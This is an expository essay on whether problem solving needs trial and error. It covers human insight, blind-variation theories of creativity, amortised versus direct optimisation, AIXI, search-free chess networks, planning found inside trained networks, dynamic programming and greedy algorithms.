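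Cziko suggests that the brain produces one rearrangement after another until it recognises a useful one. This is possible, but somebody who remembers that a rectangle's diagonals are equal has a good reason to draw the second one early. Watching an ape sit still can't show whether it is testing ideas. Campbell himself thought his account of thinking was very difficult to test.

There is better evidence that insight depends on earlier experience. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch reported that most of the young laboratory chimpanzees he tested failed to rake in food with a stick, but succeeded easily after a few days of playing with sticks. They were not trying to get food while they played, so they could make mistakes with the sticks before those mistakes mattered.

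### A step backwards in the river puzzle

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, and compared what they said with the steps of a computer program. They found that people often use *means-ends analysis*. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal. For example, a parent who has to get a child to nursery school needs to cover the distance, and can do that by car. If the car won't start because the battery is flat, the new goal is to get a battery from a garage.

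Means-ends analysis isn't blind, because the difference suggests the action. But it can make a necessary digression hard to find. In the hobbits-and-orcs puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river in a boat that holds two and can't cross empty. If orcs ever outnumber hobbits on a bank where there are any hobbits, they eat them. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings:

| Crossing | Who crosses | Travellers now on the far bank |
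|---|---|---|
| 1 | two orcs go over | 2 |
| 2 | one orc comes back | 1 |
| 3 | two orcs go over | 3 |
| 4 | one orc comes back | 2 |
| 5 | two hobbits go over | 4 |
| 6 | one hobbit and one orc come back | 2 |
| 7 | two hobbits go over | 4 |
| 8 | one orc comes back | 3 |
| 9 | two orcs go over | 5 |
| 10 | one orc comes back | 4 |
| 11 | two orcs go over | 6 |

There are a few alternatives near the beginning and the end, but every solution includes the sixth crossing, which brings back one hobbit and one orc. Before it, two hobbits and two orcs are on the far bank. If one of them takes the boat back alone, orcs will outnumber hobbits on one of the banks. The only other safe move is to undo the previous crossing, and both moves take two travellers away from the goal. John Thomas (1974) and Robin Jeffries and colleagues (1977) found that people solving the puzzle tended to get stuck at this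 point.

The difficulty comes from how the solver measures progress, not from the number of possibilities, since there are only two safe moves and one of them leads back to the position the solver has just left. Jeffries and colleagues explained people's choices by supposing that people judge moves by a rough measure of progress and avoid positions they remember visiting.

The digression disappears if one counts the travellers on the far bank only when the boat has returned to the near bank. The count is then 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so it stays level once but never falls. A solver who thinks in round trips therefore has less reason to reject the sixth crossing, though they still have to find it.

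### How blind is a human guess?

Whether human guesses are blind depends partly on what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings. Variation is *random*, in one sense, if every variant is equally likely. It is *undirected* if the factors that decide which variants succeed do not influence which variants appear. It is *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance whether a variant will succeed.

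Biologists call mutation blind because it is undirected. But when an engine won't turn and a mechanic thinks of checking the battery, the symptom that brings the idea to mind also makes it likely to succeed. The guess is directed, even though it may be wrong. Kronfeldner argues that human hypotheses are often guided this way, so the comparison with mutation fails. These hypotheses are still blind in the weaker sense that people don't know whether they are right, but she thinks few people would deny that. In her view, the two sides mostly agree about the facts and disagree about whether to describe them in Darwin's terms.

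Simonton's formulas treat blindness as a matter of degree. He gives each idea three values between 0 and 1:

- *p* is its initial probability, which is high if the solver thinks of it at once.
- *u* is its utility, or how useful it finally turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the solver knew about that utility beforehand.

He then defines the idea's creativity, *c*, and its *sightedness*, *s*, as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

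s = p × u × v

The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea is. Suppose an idea was unlikely to occur to the solver (*p* = 0.1), was very useful (*u* = 0.9), and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.05. When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, all three values are 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0.

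It follows that a highly creative idea has to be fairly blind. But that is because Simonton made surprise part of the definition of creativity, and he acknowledges that anyone who rejects the definition can reject the conclusion. The conclusion also matters less to someone who only wants a good solution. The mathematician's answer is as useful as it could be, and the formulas don't require useful ideas to be surprising. They imply only that solvers who go beyond what they know can't count on being right the first time.

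Simonton makes two predictions that don't follow from the definition alone. If creative people don't know which ideas will work, they should usually produce many that they don't use, and the quality of their ideas should go up and down instead of rising steadily. He says the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if a large, representative sample showed that highly creative people usually get their best ideas on the first try. He thinks case studies can illustrate the theory but not confirm it.

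### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

The most disputed case study concerns the 45 numbered and dated sketches that Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) describes how Simonton separated the figures in these sketches to get 79 images, then asked people to order them by progress towards the finished painting. People largely agreed on the order, which showed that Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version. One sketch, for example, shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder that doesn't appear in the painting. Simonton took this as evidence of blind variation.

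Gabora objects that other people's judgements of similarity may not match Picasso's. Like the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Richard Hass, she also objects that Picasso was working on several parts of the painting. If he drew the horse, then the mother, then the horse again, the sequence could look like backtracking even if each figure was improving steadily.

Gabora also thinks that the sketches reveal too little about the thoughts behind them. Drawing the mother on the ladder may have shown Picasso the effect a mother with a dead child would have, and so helped him draw her differently later. If so, the sketch was a useful step in working out what to paint, even though it looks like a false start when judged as a version of the painting. When Gabora compared the sketches to the tip of an iceberg, Simonton replied that the tip is enough to see which way the iceberg is moving. She answered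 that it reveals little about the shape of the ice underneath.

Gabora's broader objection is that natural selection explains change only where variation is close to random. If expertise and memory guide a person's ideas, they explain the improvement and leave less for selection to explain. Human memory stores related things so that one can bring another to mind, so she thinks creative people produce a few well-chosen ideas instead of many random ones. Each idea also changes the standard by which the person judges the next, so successive ideas don't compete under the same conditions, unlike organisms in one generation. Simonton replied that Picasso kept his earlier sketches and could still choose among them.

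By 2022 Simonton had stopped calling the theory Darwinian and said he had been wrong to equate blind variation with random variation. He had also stopped treating the *equal-odds rule* as a test of the theory. Hass and Weisberg, among others, had challenged this rule, which holds that the proportion of a person's works that succeed doesn't depend on how many they produce. These changes answer the objection that ideas don't reproduce like organisms, but not Gabora's suggestion that people need only a few candidates.

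Picasso drew things he didn't use, so he had false starts in at least that sense. We can't tell from the sketches how blindly he was working, because that depends on what he expected of each one before he drew it.

### Drafts that don't work yet

A ship can spend a year in dry dock, unable to float, and this does no harm as long as nobody launches it. In evolution, every generation has to survive and reproduce, so a lineage can't spend a thousand generations with half a heart while a better one evolves.

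People can also go back and change an early decision. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart, and then goes back up. In the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, this was a fairly direct route. As necks got longer, a slightly longer nerve worked in each generation, while moving it to the other side of the artery would have required a large change in how the embryo grows. An engineer who noticed the detour in a drawing could erase it and draw a shorter route.

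Another advantage people have is that they can work out which part of a design made it fail. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions about staff, shops and advertising, and after many years gets one bit of information about all of them. If the business fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a war on the other side of the world. Evolution deals with this problem by brute force, over many lives, without identifying which variant caused which death.

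Branwen compares methods of training computer programs to show how much this information can reduce the number of attempts needed. Some methods make thousands of slightly different versions of a program, let them all play a game, and use their final scores to produce a new version. Other methods adjust the program's individual choices, although they may crudely treat every move in a winning game as good and every move in a losing game as bad. Even this crude approach needed three to ten times fewer games in one comparison. PILCO, which builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to trace how each action affected the result, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while some standard methods can struggle to do so in 10,000.

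Learning from fewer attempts takes more computation. Branwen notes that PILCO can't handle problems much more complicated than the pole and cart. People face a similar limit. An engineer may be able to find a broken bolt, but can't trace every cause of a company's decline because too many are mixed together.

### Fast searches with a slow test behind them

Even when people search by trial and error, earlier trial and error may have improved how they search. The LessWrong writer alkjash popularised the phrase "babble and prune" in 2018 by comparing thought to the way babies learn to speak. A baby makes all sorts of sounds and gradually drops those that aren't part of its language. It can then try out words without going through every sound a human mouth can make.

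Campbell described layers of this kind. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, he thought that knowledge from earlier trials can act as a *vicarious selector*, which rejects a bad idea before it fails in the environment. For example, a child who has burned a hand on a stove can reject the idea of touching it again without getting another burn. The selector can also change through variation and selection, so a slower search can improve a faster one. Facilitated variation has a similar effect in evolution, where past selection has made some new forms easier to produce. Campbell's account is compatible with johnswentworth's view that people mostly solve problems by breaking them into small pieces, because people may have learned from earlier failures which pieces to look for.

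Fast searches can also go wrong faster, and Branwen argues that they need a slower test behind them that measures what matters. The fast search uses signals that arrive often, such as a company's daily number of users. These signals can mislead, since a company can gain users every day while losing money on each of them. Bankruptcy comes much later and gives little information about what went wrong, but a company can't avoid it forever by switching to a statistic that looks better.

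Researchers at DeepMind used both kinds of test in 2018 to train programs to play capture the flag, a game in which teams try to take each other's flag. Wins and losses alone gave too little information for the programs to learn quickly, so each program also learned from points it received during a match. But a program can collect points in ways that don't help its team win. The researchers therefore trained 30 programs and replaced the less successful ones with altered copies of the better ones. The copies differed in the value they gave to events in the game, so selecting programs by the slow test of winning matches also improved the signals that guided the faster learning.

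An outer test doesn't guarantee improvement. Branwen points out that a company can't copy itself as exactly as a bacterium can, so bankruptcy removes bad companies without filling the economy with copies of the best ones. A large company may also take decades to fail. Traditional farming had regular harvests and fairly simple causes and effects, so farmers unsurprisingly found some good methods. Traditional medicine had a harder problem because many patients recover whatever the healer does, and Branwen thinks most of its remedies don't work.

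Branwen's argument gives a good reason to test fast methods against real results, but it doesn't show that the test has to be a disaster. In the capture-the-flag experiment, failure meant only a lost game and a deleted program. When a company goes bankrupt, people lose their jobs and savings, but other companies can learn from the failure and take over some of the work. How much harm the test does depends on what fails and whether anyone is left to use the result.

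## Does a direct optimiser do without search?

The programs that learned to play capture the flag respond to what is on the screen using what they learned in practice games, without replaying those games before each move. A chess program that plans ahead works out the best move afresh from the position on the board. In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge called the first approach *amortised* optimisation and the second *direct* optimisation. A direct optimiser sounds like a way to avoid trial and error, because it chooses the best option to begin with.

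### The two formulas

To write a direct optimiser as a formula, let *x* be the problem, *A* the set of possible answers, and *L(x, y)* the loss, a number that is higher the worse *y* is as an answer to *x*. The output is

y* = argmin L(x, y), taken over all y in A

where "argmin" means the option with the lowest number. If a van has to make five deliveries, *x* is the list of addresses, *A* contains the 120 possible orders, and *L* is the length of the drive. A direct optimiser could measure all 120 routes and choose the shortest.

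An amortised optimiser learns from a set *D* of problems that come with answers. It uses a function *f_φ*, such as a neural network, where *φ* stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. Training chooses

φ* = argmin E[d(y, f_φ(x))], taken over all φ

where *E* is the average over the pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*, and *d* measures how far the function's answer is from the recorded one. The answer to a new problem *x* is then *f_φ\*(x)*. A delivery company could train a network on ten thousand past days, each with its shortest route, and the network would then propose a route for tomorrow in one quick calculation. The company does the expensive work once and spreads it over all the later answers, which is why the method is called amortised.

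*L* measures how good a route is, while *d* measures only how closely the network reproduces the routes in its examples. If those routes were poor, a perfectly trained network would produce poor routes too.

Millidge wrote his formulas for a statistics problem, where *x* is the data and *θ* is the hidden quantities that might explain it. His direct formula was θ* = argmin KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)], taken over *θ*. Here *p* is a probability model, *q* is an approximate distribution over *θ*, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. A reader objected that *p(x, θ)* is a distribution over the data as well as *θ*, and suggested *p(θ | x)*, the probability of *θ* given the data. The suggested version is tidier but gives the same answer, because the two differ only by a constant factor when the data is fixed.

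The reader's other correction is more important. *θ* can't be the thing to adjust, because it is what *q* assigns probabilities to. The formula needs separate parameters *ψ* that set the shape of *q*:

ψ* = argmin KL[q_ψ(θ) ‖ p(θ | x)], taken over all ψ

Millidge's amortised formula, θ* = argmin E[L(θ*, f_φ(x))], taken over *φ*, has a similar slip, because minimising over *φ* gives a value of *φ*, not *θ*. The reader also suggested simpler versions close to the van formulas above, but the loss in the direct version left out *x*, so a direct optimiser would give the same answer to every problem.

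Millidge argued that the two methods would differ even with unlimited computing. A direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would only model its examples perfectly. Another reader replied that one could use that computing to produce more examples until they included the best answers. That seems right, but something other than the network would then have to find those answers.

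Many systems combine trained networks with search. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used its networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and then searched among the possible continuations.

### AIXI, the extreme case

AIXI is a theoretical agent that takes direct optimisation to its limit. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats the theory it belongs to as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

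AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a_k* and then receives an observation *o_k* and a reward *r_k*. Its life ends after cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

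1. *Weigh the possible worlds.* Each *q* is a program that could be producing everything AIXI observes, and *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum covers every program that fits what has happened so far and would go on to produce the future in question. A program of *ℓ(q)* bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one.
2. *Evaluate every course of action.* For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards still to come. It then works backwards from the end of its life. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will then take its best action.
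3. *Take the best.* "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose AIXI has two presses left on a machine with two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the left gives nothing and the right gives a reward of 3. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI assigns the programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

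Pressing either button will show which program is correct, so AIXI can then choose the better button for its second press, which is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 on average. Pressing left first is worth 0.8 × 1 + 1.4 = 2.2 and pressing right first is worth 0.2 × 3 + 1.4 = 2.0, so AIXI presses left first.

AIXI had to calculate the value of the right button before it could reject it. It is "direct" in the sense that it takes the best of the actions it evaluates, but it evaluates bad actions too. Hutter describes AIXI's planning as a tree search through its entire life. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, there are 10²⁰ possible futures ten cycles ahead, as many as there are combinations for Simon's safe.

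AIXI can also make mistakes in the world. If the 12-bit program is the true one, the first press gives no reward and AIXI has to switch buttons. It chooses as well as it can with what it knows, but it still learns about the machine by trying it.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

To weigh the programs, AIXI needs each one's next output. Some programs run forever without further output, and no general method can distinguish all of these from programs that are merely slow. A computer could run every program in parallel and add each one's weight when its output appeared, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing.

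A less demanding standard is *limit computability*. A function is limit computable if some procedure gives preliminary answers that eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when they have. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI with a fixed lifetime meets this standard. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI as originally defined doesn't meet it without a fixed lifetime. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this difficulty, and with a revised definition of value it is limit computable.

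One can also restrict the programs. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable variant of AIXI that runs all programs up to a certain length, for up to a certain time in each cycle, and picks the best output. Even a limit of 100 bits leaves about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to try, so this is still hopeless in practice. A more practical approximation samples some possible futures instead of examining them all. According to Hutter, it learned by trial and error to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

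### How AIXI's choice depends on its prior

AIXI's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to programs before it has seen anything. These weights depend on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. When AIXI's prior is used only to predict a sequence of data, changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of computer can greatly affect which actions AIXI takes.

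A *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow almost any fixed set of instructions. It gives a high weight to a world that behaves normally while AIXI obeys the instructions but never rewards AIXI again if it disobeys even once. As long as AIXI obeys, nothing it observes can count against this belief.

For example, suppose rewards are scaled so that every course of action has a value between 0 and 1, and AIXI assigns the punishing world a hundred times the probability of all the others combined. Disobeying then has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the expected value of obeying is 0.02, AIXI will obey for as long as that expectation holds, even if disobeying would actually bring a reward of 1.

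Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which every action looks equally good to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. Both priors are artificial, but they show that AIXI isn't guaranteed to do well with every choice of universal computer. With these priors, AIXI evaluates every option and still chooses badly because its beliefs are wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that it can help to add exploration, where the agent tries actions that don't look best.

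### Chess without looking ahead

Amortised systems seem more promising if the aim is to avoid considering bad options. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches, judge each legal move for a twentieth of a second. From the resulting 15 billion or so judgements, the network learned to predict Stockfish's judgement of any move in any position.

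The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score, without calculating the opponent's replies. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. In the team's own tournament, its rating was about 2300, compared with about 2500 for AlphaZero, a program that combines a network with search, and 2700 for Stockfish. AlphaZero's networks were rated below 1900 without search.

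The network had a weakness in won positions that a player with a plan would not usually have. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could keep switching between them without ever giving checkmate, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among them.

This network still compares the few dozen legal moves, but it doesn't examine the millions of positions that could follow. Most of the searching happened before the game, when Stockfish made 15 billion evaluations. At a twentieth of a second each, these took the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor.

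Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported in 2024 that a better way of representing the board let a chess network match Ruoss's with about a thirtieth of the computing. In 2025, Jiacheng Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict both the next move and the moves that would follow it. It chose the best move more often than a similar network trained to predict only the next move. This training brings back some of the looking ahead that search provides, and it seems to help even without a separate search program.

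Robotics researchers use the same approach. *PlayPolicy* (2026) describes a planner that repeatedly evaluates candidate movements, including bad ones, in a learned model of the robot's surroundings and selects the best. A second network then learns to assign high probability to the selected movements, and at run time it proposes such movements without the planner.

Some theoretical agents also do without planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define one that predicts how much reward would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random actions. It never simulates its environment. They prove that it eventually comes as close to the best possible behaviour as its designer likes, provided that the correct predictor is among those it considers. But it still scores every action, and it may perform badly for a long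 time while it learns. Self-AIXI, another such agent, replaces AIXI's tree search with predictions of its own later actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people may plan in a similar way, since they don't know exactly what strategy they will follow.

### Looking for plans inside a network

A network that answers in one step might still evaluate several possibilities within that step. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. They used puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, so that the answers were unlikely to be obvious. In many of these puzzles, the first move makes sense only because of a later one, as when a player gives up a piece to force checkmate.

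The researchers replaced the network's internal activity for one square with its activity from a slightly different position. If this made the network much less likely to find the right move, the information stored at that square must have mattered. The square where the player's *next* move would land was unusually important, although that move was still two turns away. A simple statistical test of the network's internal activity also identified this later move 92% of the time.

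These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles. They don't show that it does so in quiet positions, or that it compares many lines of play. Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and, in some positions, considers alternative lines. How far ahead it looked depended strongly on the position.

The evidence from Sokoban is more detailed. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play using only rewards, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network processes each image several times and keeps some of its internal activity from one move to the next. It solved more levels when it had extra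 time before its first move.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues tested whether this network makes plans. From its internal activity, they could predict which way it would push a box from each square. These predictions formed routes, which often changed and improved while the network processed the image. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the network tended to follow that route, which shows that the plan affects the moves and isn't just correlated with them.

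Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in the same year. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they meet. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. This is a form of backtracking, so the network still makes false starts, but it does so before it moves a box.

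It also makes some harmless detours in the game. Taufeeque's group found in an earlier study that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Each step slightly reduces its reward, but the circling gives it more time to compute. Most of the circling stopped when the researchers gave the network that time before it had to move.

### Does training favour inner search?

Before most of these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether training would produce networks that search. One argument for expecting search was that training favours compact programs, and that a procedure for finding good moves is more compact than a list of them for every situation.

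Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replied that this confuses two kinds of simplicity, because the shortest program for a task often uses a great deal of computing. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until it happens to be in order. Programmers like short programs because they have to write them, but gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts a network whose size and running time are already fixed. If the network uses part of its computing to compare candidates, it has less left for rules that give a good answer directly.

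Vendrov's argument covers search in the sense of comparing candidates, and a network could pursue a goal in other ways, as a thermostat does. He also thought that training might still produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. Sokoban levels are close to that description, so the Sokoban results fit his view fairly well. Chess has many regularities, so the look-ahead in Leela's network is more of a problem for his view, although following a few lines for a few moves is very different from comparing thousands of positions.

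Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". johnswentworth uses it for any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan that scores well, so breaking a problem into small pieces counts as search. Vendrov replied that people who solve problems that way may consider only a few dozen possibilities, which he would not call much of a search. He pointed out that the standard method for solving linear equations finds the answer without considering any wrong ones. A perfect estimate of every option's value would also make comparing whole futures unnecessary.

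Millidge had a different reason to doubt that networks contain powerful direct optimisers. He thought such optimisers need repeated steps and branching, while many networks pass information through a fixed number of layers once. A reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. The chess results support this reply to some extent, since Leela's network has no loops and still looks ahead. But a fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform. Language models can get round this limit by writing out their reasoning, because each word they write becomes an input to the next pass. They can then try an approach in writing and abandon it.

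The experiments show that training can produce some inner search, but not how often it does. Researchers have examined only a few networks closely, and they chose games in which planning is useful.

### False starts, digressions and harm

A direct optimiser with a correct model of the world can avoid false starts in its actions, but it still makes them in its calculations, where it rejects nearly every option it evaluates. If it has to discover how the world works, it can make false starts in its actions too, as AIXI does with the buttons.

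A direct optimiser must still take any detour the route requires, but it finds the detour more easily. In the river puzzle, a planner that evaluates whole sequences of crossings by where they end isn't steered away from the sixth crossing.

A direct optimiser also won't avoid harmful intermediate states unless its objective counts them heavily enough. AIXI adds up its rewards, so it will choose a future with rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over one with 3, 3 and 3, even if the two zeros stand for a famine.

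An amortised system comes closer to avoiding false starts altogether. If it doesn't search internally, it can produce a good answer without considering a bad one. But somebody or something had to find the answers it learned from, and it may do badly on problems unlike its examples. If the delivery network's examples included no rivers, it might send a van to the wrong side of one, and the driver would make a false start and have to turn round.

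A direct optimiser can also learn digressions from its examples. Ruoss's network can sacrifice a piece because Stockfish gave high scores to good sacrifices. A direct optimiser can learn harmful steps in the same way. If the recorded drivers saved time by speeding past a school, a network trained to copy them will tend to do the same, and its training objective doesn't include the danger to the children.

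## When can a search go straight to the answer?

A solver never has to backtrack if, at every step, it can tell which options still lead to a solution. Mathematicians and computer scientists have found several conditions that make this possible. All of them require the solver to have some information about the problem before it starts.

### A perfect evaluator

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the American mathematician Richard Bellman studied problems in which someone makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. He thought the obvious method, comparing the outcomes of every possible series, demanded too much information, because a person only needs to know what to do now, given the present state. With ten options at each of 20 stages, there are 10²⁰ series to compare.

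Let *f_N(p)* be the best final result that anyone could get from state *p* with *N* decisions left, and let *T_k(p)* be the state that option *k* leads to. Then

f_N(p) = max f_{N−1}(T_k(p)), taken over all options k

A state is worth as much as the best state one step away from it. Someone who knows these values can repeatedly move to the neighboring state with the highest value. They never have to undo a step, because each step keeps the best possible result within reach.

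A perfect evaluator also removes digressions, since a step is a digression only by the measure the search uses. In the hobbits-and-orcs puzzle, the sixth crossing no longer looks like a step backwards when the measure is the number of crossings still needed, which falls from six to five. Undoing the previous crossing would raise that number to seven.

The values must be detailed enough to show progress. A perfect evaluator with only the values "win", "draw" and "loss" could leave a chess player switching between winning moves forever, as Ruoss's network sometimes did. Counting the moves left until checkmate prevents this.

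When chance affects the result, the best step can still turn out badly. Bellman imagined someone with two gold mines and one delicate machine, which may break beyond repair each time it is used. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. In the first, the machine has a 90% chance of surviving and bringing up a tenth of the gold, so the expected gain is 9 kilograms. In the second, it has a 60% chance of surviving and bringing up half, so the expected gain is 30 kilograms. Bellman's rule is to divide the expected gain by the chance of losing the machine. This gives 9/0.1 = 90 for the first mine and 30/0.4 = 75 for the second, so the owner should start with the first. Even this best choice has a 10% chance of losing the machine on its first use. Bellman also mentions a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro, which shows that this kind of simple rule doesn't work for more complicated decisions.

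Someone has to calculate the values, usually by working backwards from the end. With 1,000 possible states, ten options and 20 stages, this takes 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible sequences of options. *Optimal Value Functions*, a set of notes on learning from rewards, describes the same task as solving one equation for each state. It adds that a table with a value for every action in every state stores the results of all the one-step searches, so the solver can choose an action without looking ahead.

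Having too many states often prevents a search from going straight to the answer. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Richard E. Bellman*, Bellman observed in 1965 that a computer could store every state of a chess endgame. The computer starts with the checkmates and works backwards to the positions that lead to them. A king and rook against a king have at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 arrangements, or 524,288 if we count whose turn it is. Each further piece multiplies this by about 60. Programmers have since completed tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, and a player who consults them never makes a wrong move in those endings. But a game starts with 32 pieces, which is too many for such a table. Making the tables also meant evaluating both losing and winning positions.

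### Asking whether a partial answer will work

Sometimes a solver can manage with much less information than a table of values. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* can each be true or false, and the task is to satisfy

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Two of the eight combinations work. Suppose also that the solver has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers one type of question correctly. This oracle reveals only whether there is some way to complete a partial answer. The solver can then settle one variable at a time:

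1. Is there a solution with *x* true? The oracle's answer is yes, so the solver makes *x* true.
2. Is there a solution with *x* and *y* both true? The answer is no, because *x* requires *z* to be true and *y* requires it to be false. The solver makes *y* false, and doesn't need to check this, because there is a solution with *x* true and *y* has only two possible values.
3. Is there a solution with *x* true, *y* false and *z* true? The answer is yes, and the problem is solved.

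Without the oracle, a solver might set *x* and *y* to true, find that neither value of *z* works, and go back to change *y*. With the oracle, the solver still considers setting *y* to true but never does so. A search can therefore consider bad options without adopting any of them.

*Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) proves that this method works for every formula of this kind that has a solution. The solver first asks whether a solution exists, then asks one question for each variable. After every step, the choices made so far belong to at least one complete solution, so the solver can't reach a dead end. A formula with 100 variables takes 101 questions, although there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. Computer scientists call a problem *self-reducible* if one can find a solution by asking yes-or-no questions about smaller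 versions of the problem.

The method can also find the best solution. A delivery company could ask whether there is a route shorter than 500 kilometres, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. If the shortest route is under 1,000 kilometres, about 20 questions are enough to find its length to the nearest metre. Further questions can then work out the route itself, piece by piece.

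Knowing that a solution exists isn't always enough to find it directly. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 must have smaller factors, but this calculation doesn't show what they are. Hadzilacos notes that there is a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find its factors, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. An oracle that could tell whether a number has a factor between 2 and any chosen limit would be enough to find one, because the solver could keep halving the range until only one possibility was left.

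Building an oracle may be as hard as solving the problem. No known method quickly answers the yes-or-no question for every logical formula, and most computer scientists think none exists. In *The (Im)possibility of Simple Search-To-Decision Reductions for Approximation Problems*, Golovnev, Guo and colleagues observe that for many problems the fastest known way to tell whether a solution exists is, in effect, to find one.

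An inexact oracle can lead a solver far from the best solution. Suppose an oracle estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each choice, and its estimate can be up to 10% too high. A solver that always follows the lower estimate may raise the lowest achievable cost by up to 10% at every step. After 50 choices between two options, the final cost could be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times the lowest possible. Golovnev and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that relies only on such estimates can do much better without far more queries to the oracle.

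For some problems, even an oracle that is nearly right about every partial answer is almost useless for finding a good solution. Suppose a formula has many conditions, each of which names three true-or-false variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations. Choosing every value at random then satisfies about 7/8 of the conditions. Golovnev and colleagues prove that for some large formulas of this kind, and some oracles with only a small error, a solver can't do significantly better than that with any feasible number of questions. The solver in their proof can't look at the formula, and the oracle's errors fall in the least helpful places, so estimates can be much more useful in practice.

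### When taking the best item is always right

Some problems have a structure that makes the oracle unnecessary. A *greedy* method takes the most attractive option at each step and never reconsiders it. *When Greedy Algorithms are Perfect* (2014) gives the example of choosing a cheap set of lines to form the backbone of a power network. Suppose the possible lines between four towns have these costs, in millions:

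| Line | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At each step, the greedy method builds the cheapest remaining line that doesn't complete a loop. It builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because A and C are already connected through B, and builds C–D. The total is 7 million, and no other way of connecting the towns costs less.

The same method can fail when assigning people to jobs. Suppose Ann is worth 10 as an editor and 9 as a printer, while Bob is worth 9 as an editor and 1 as a printer. A greedy manager makes Ann the editor, which leaves Bob as the printer, for a total of 11, although making Ann the printer and Bob the editor would give 18.

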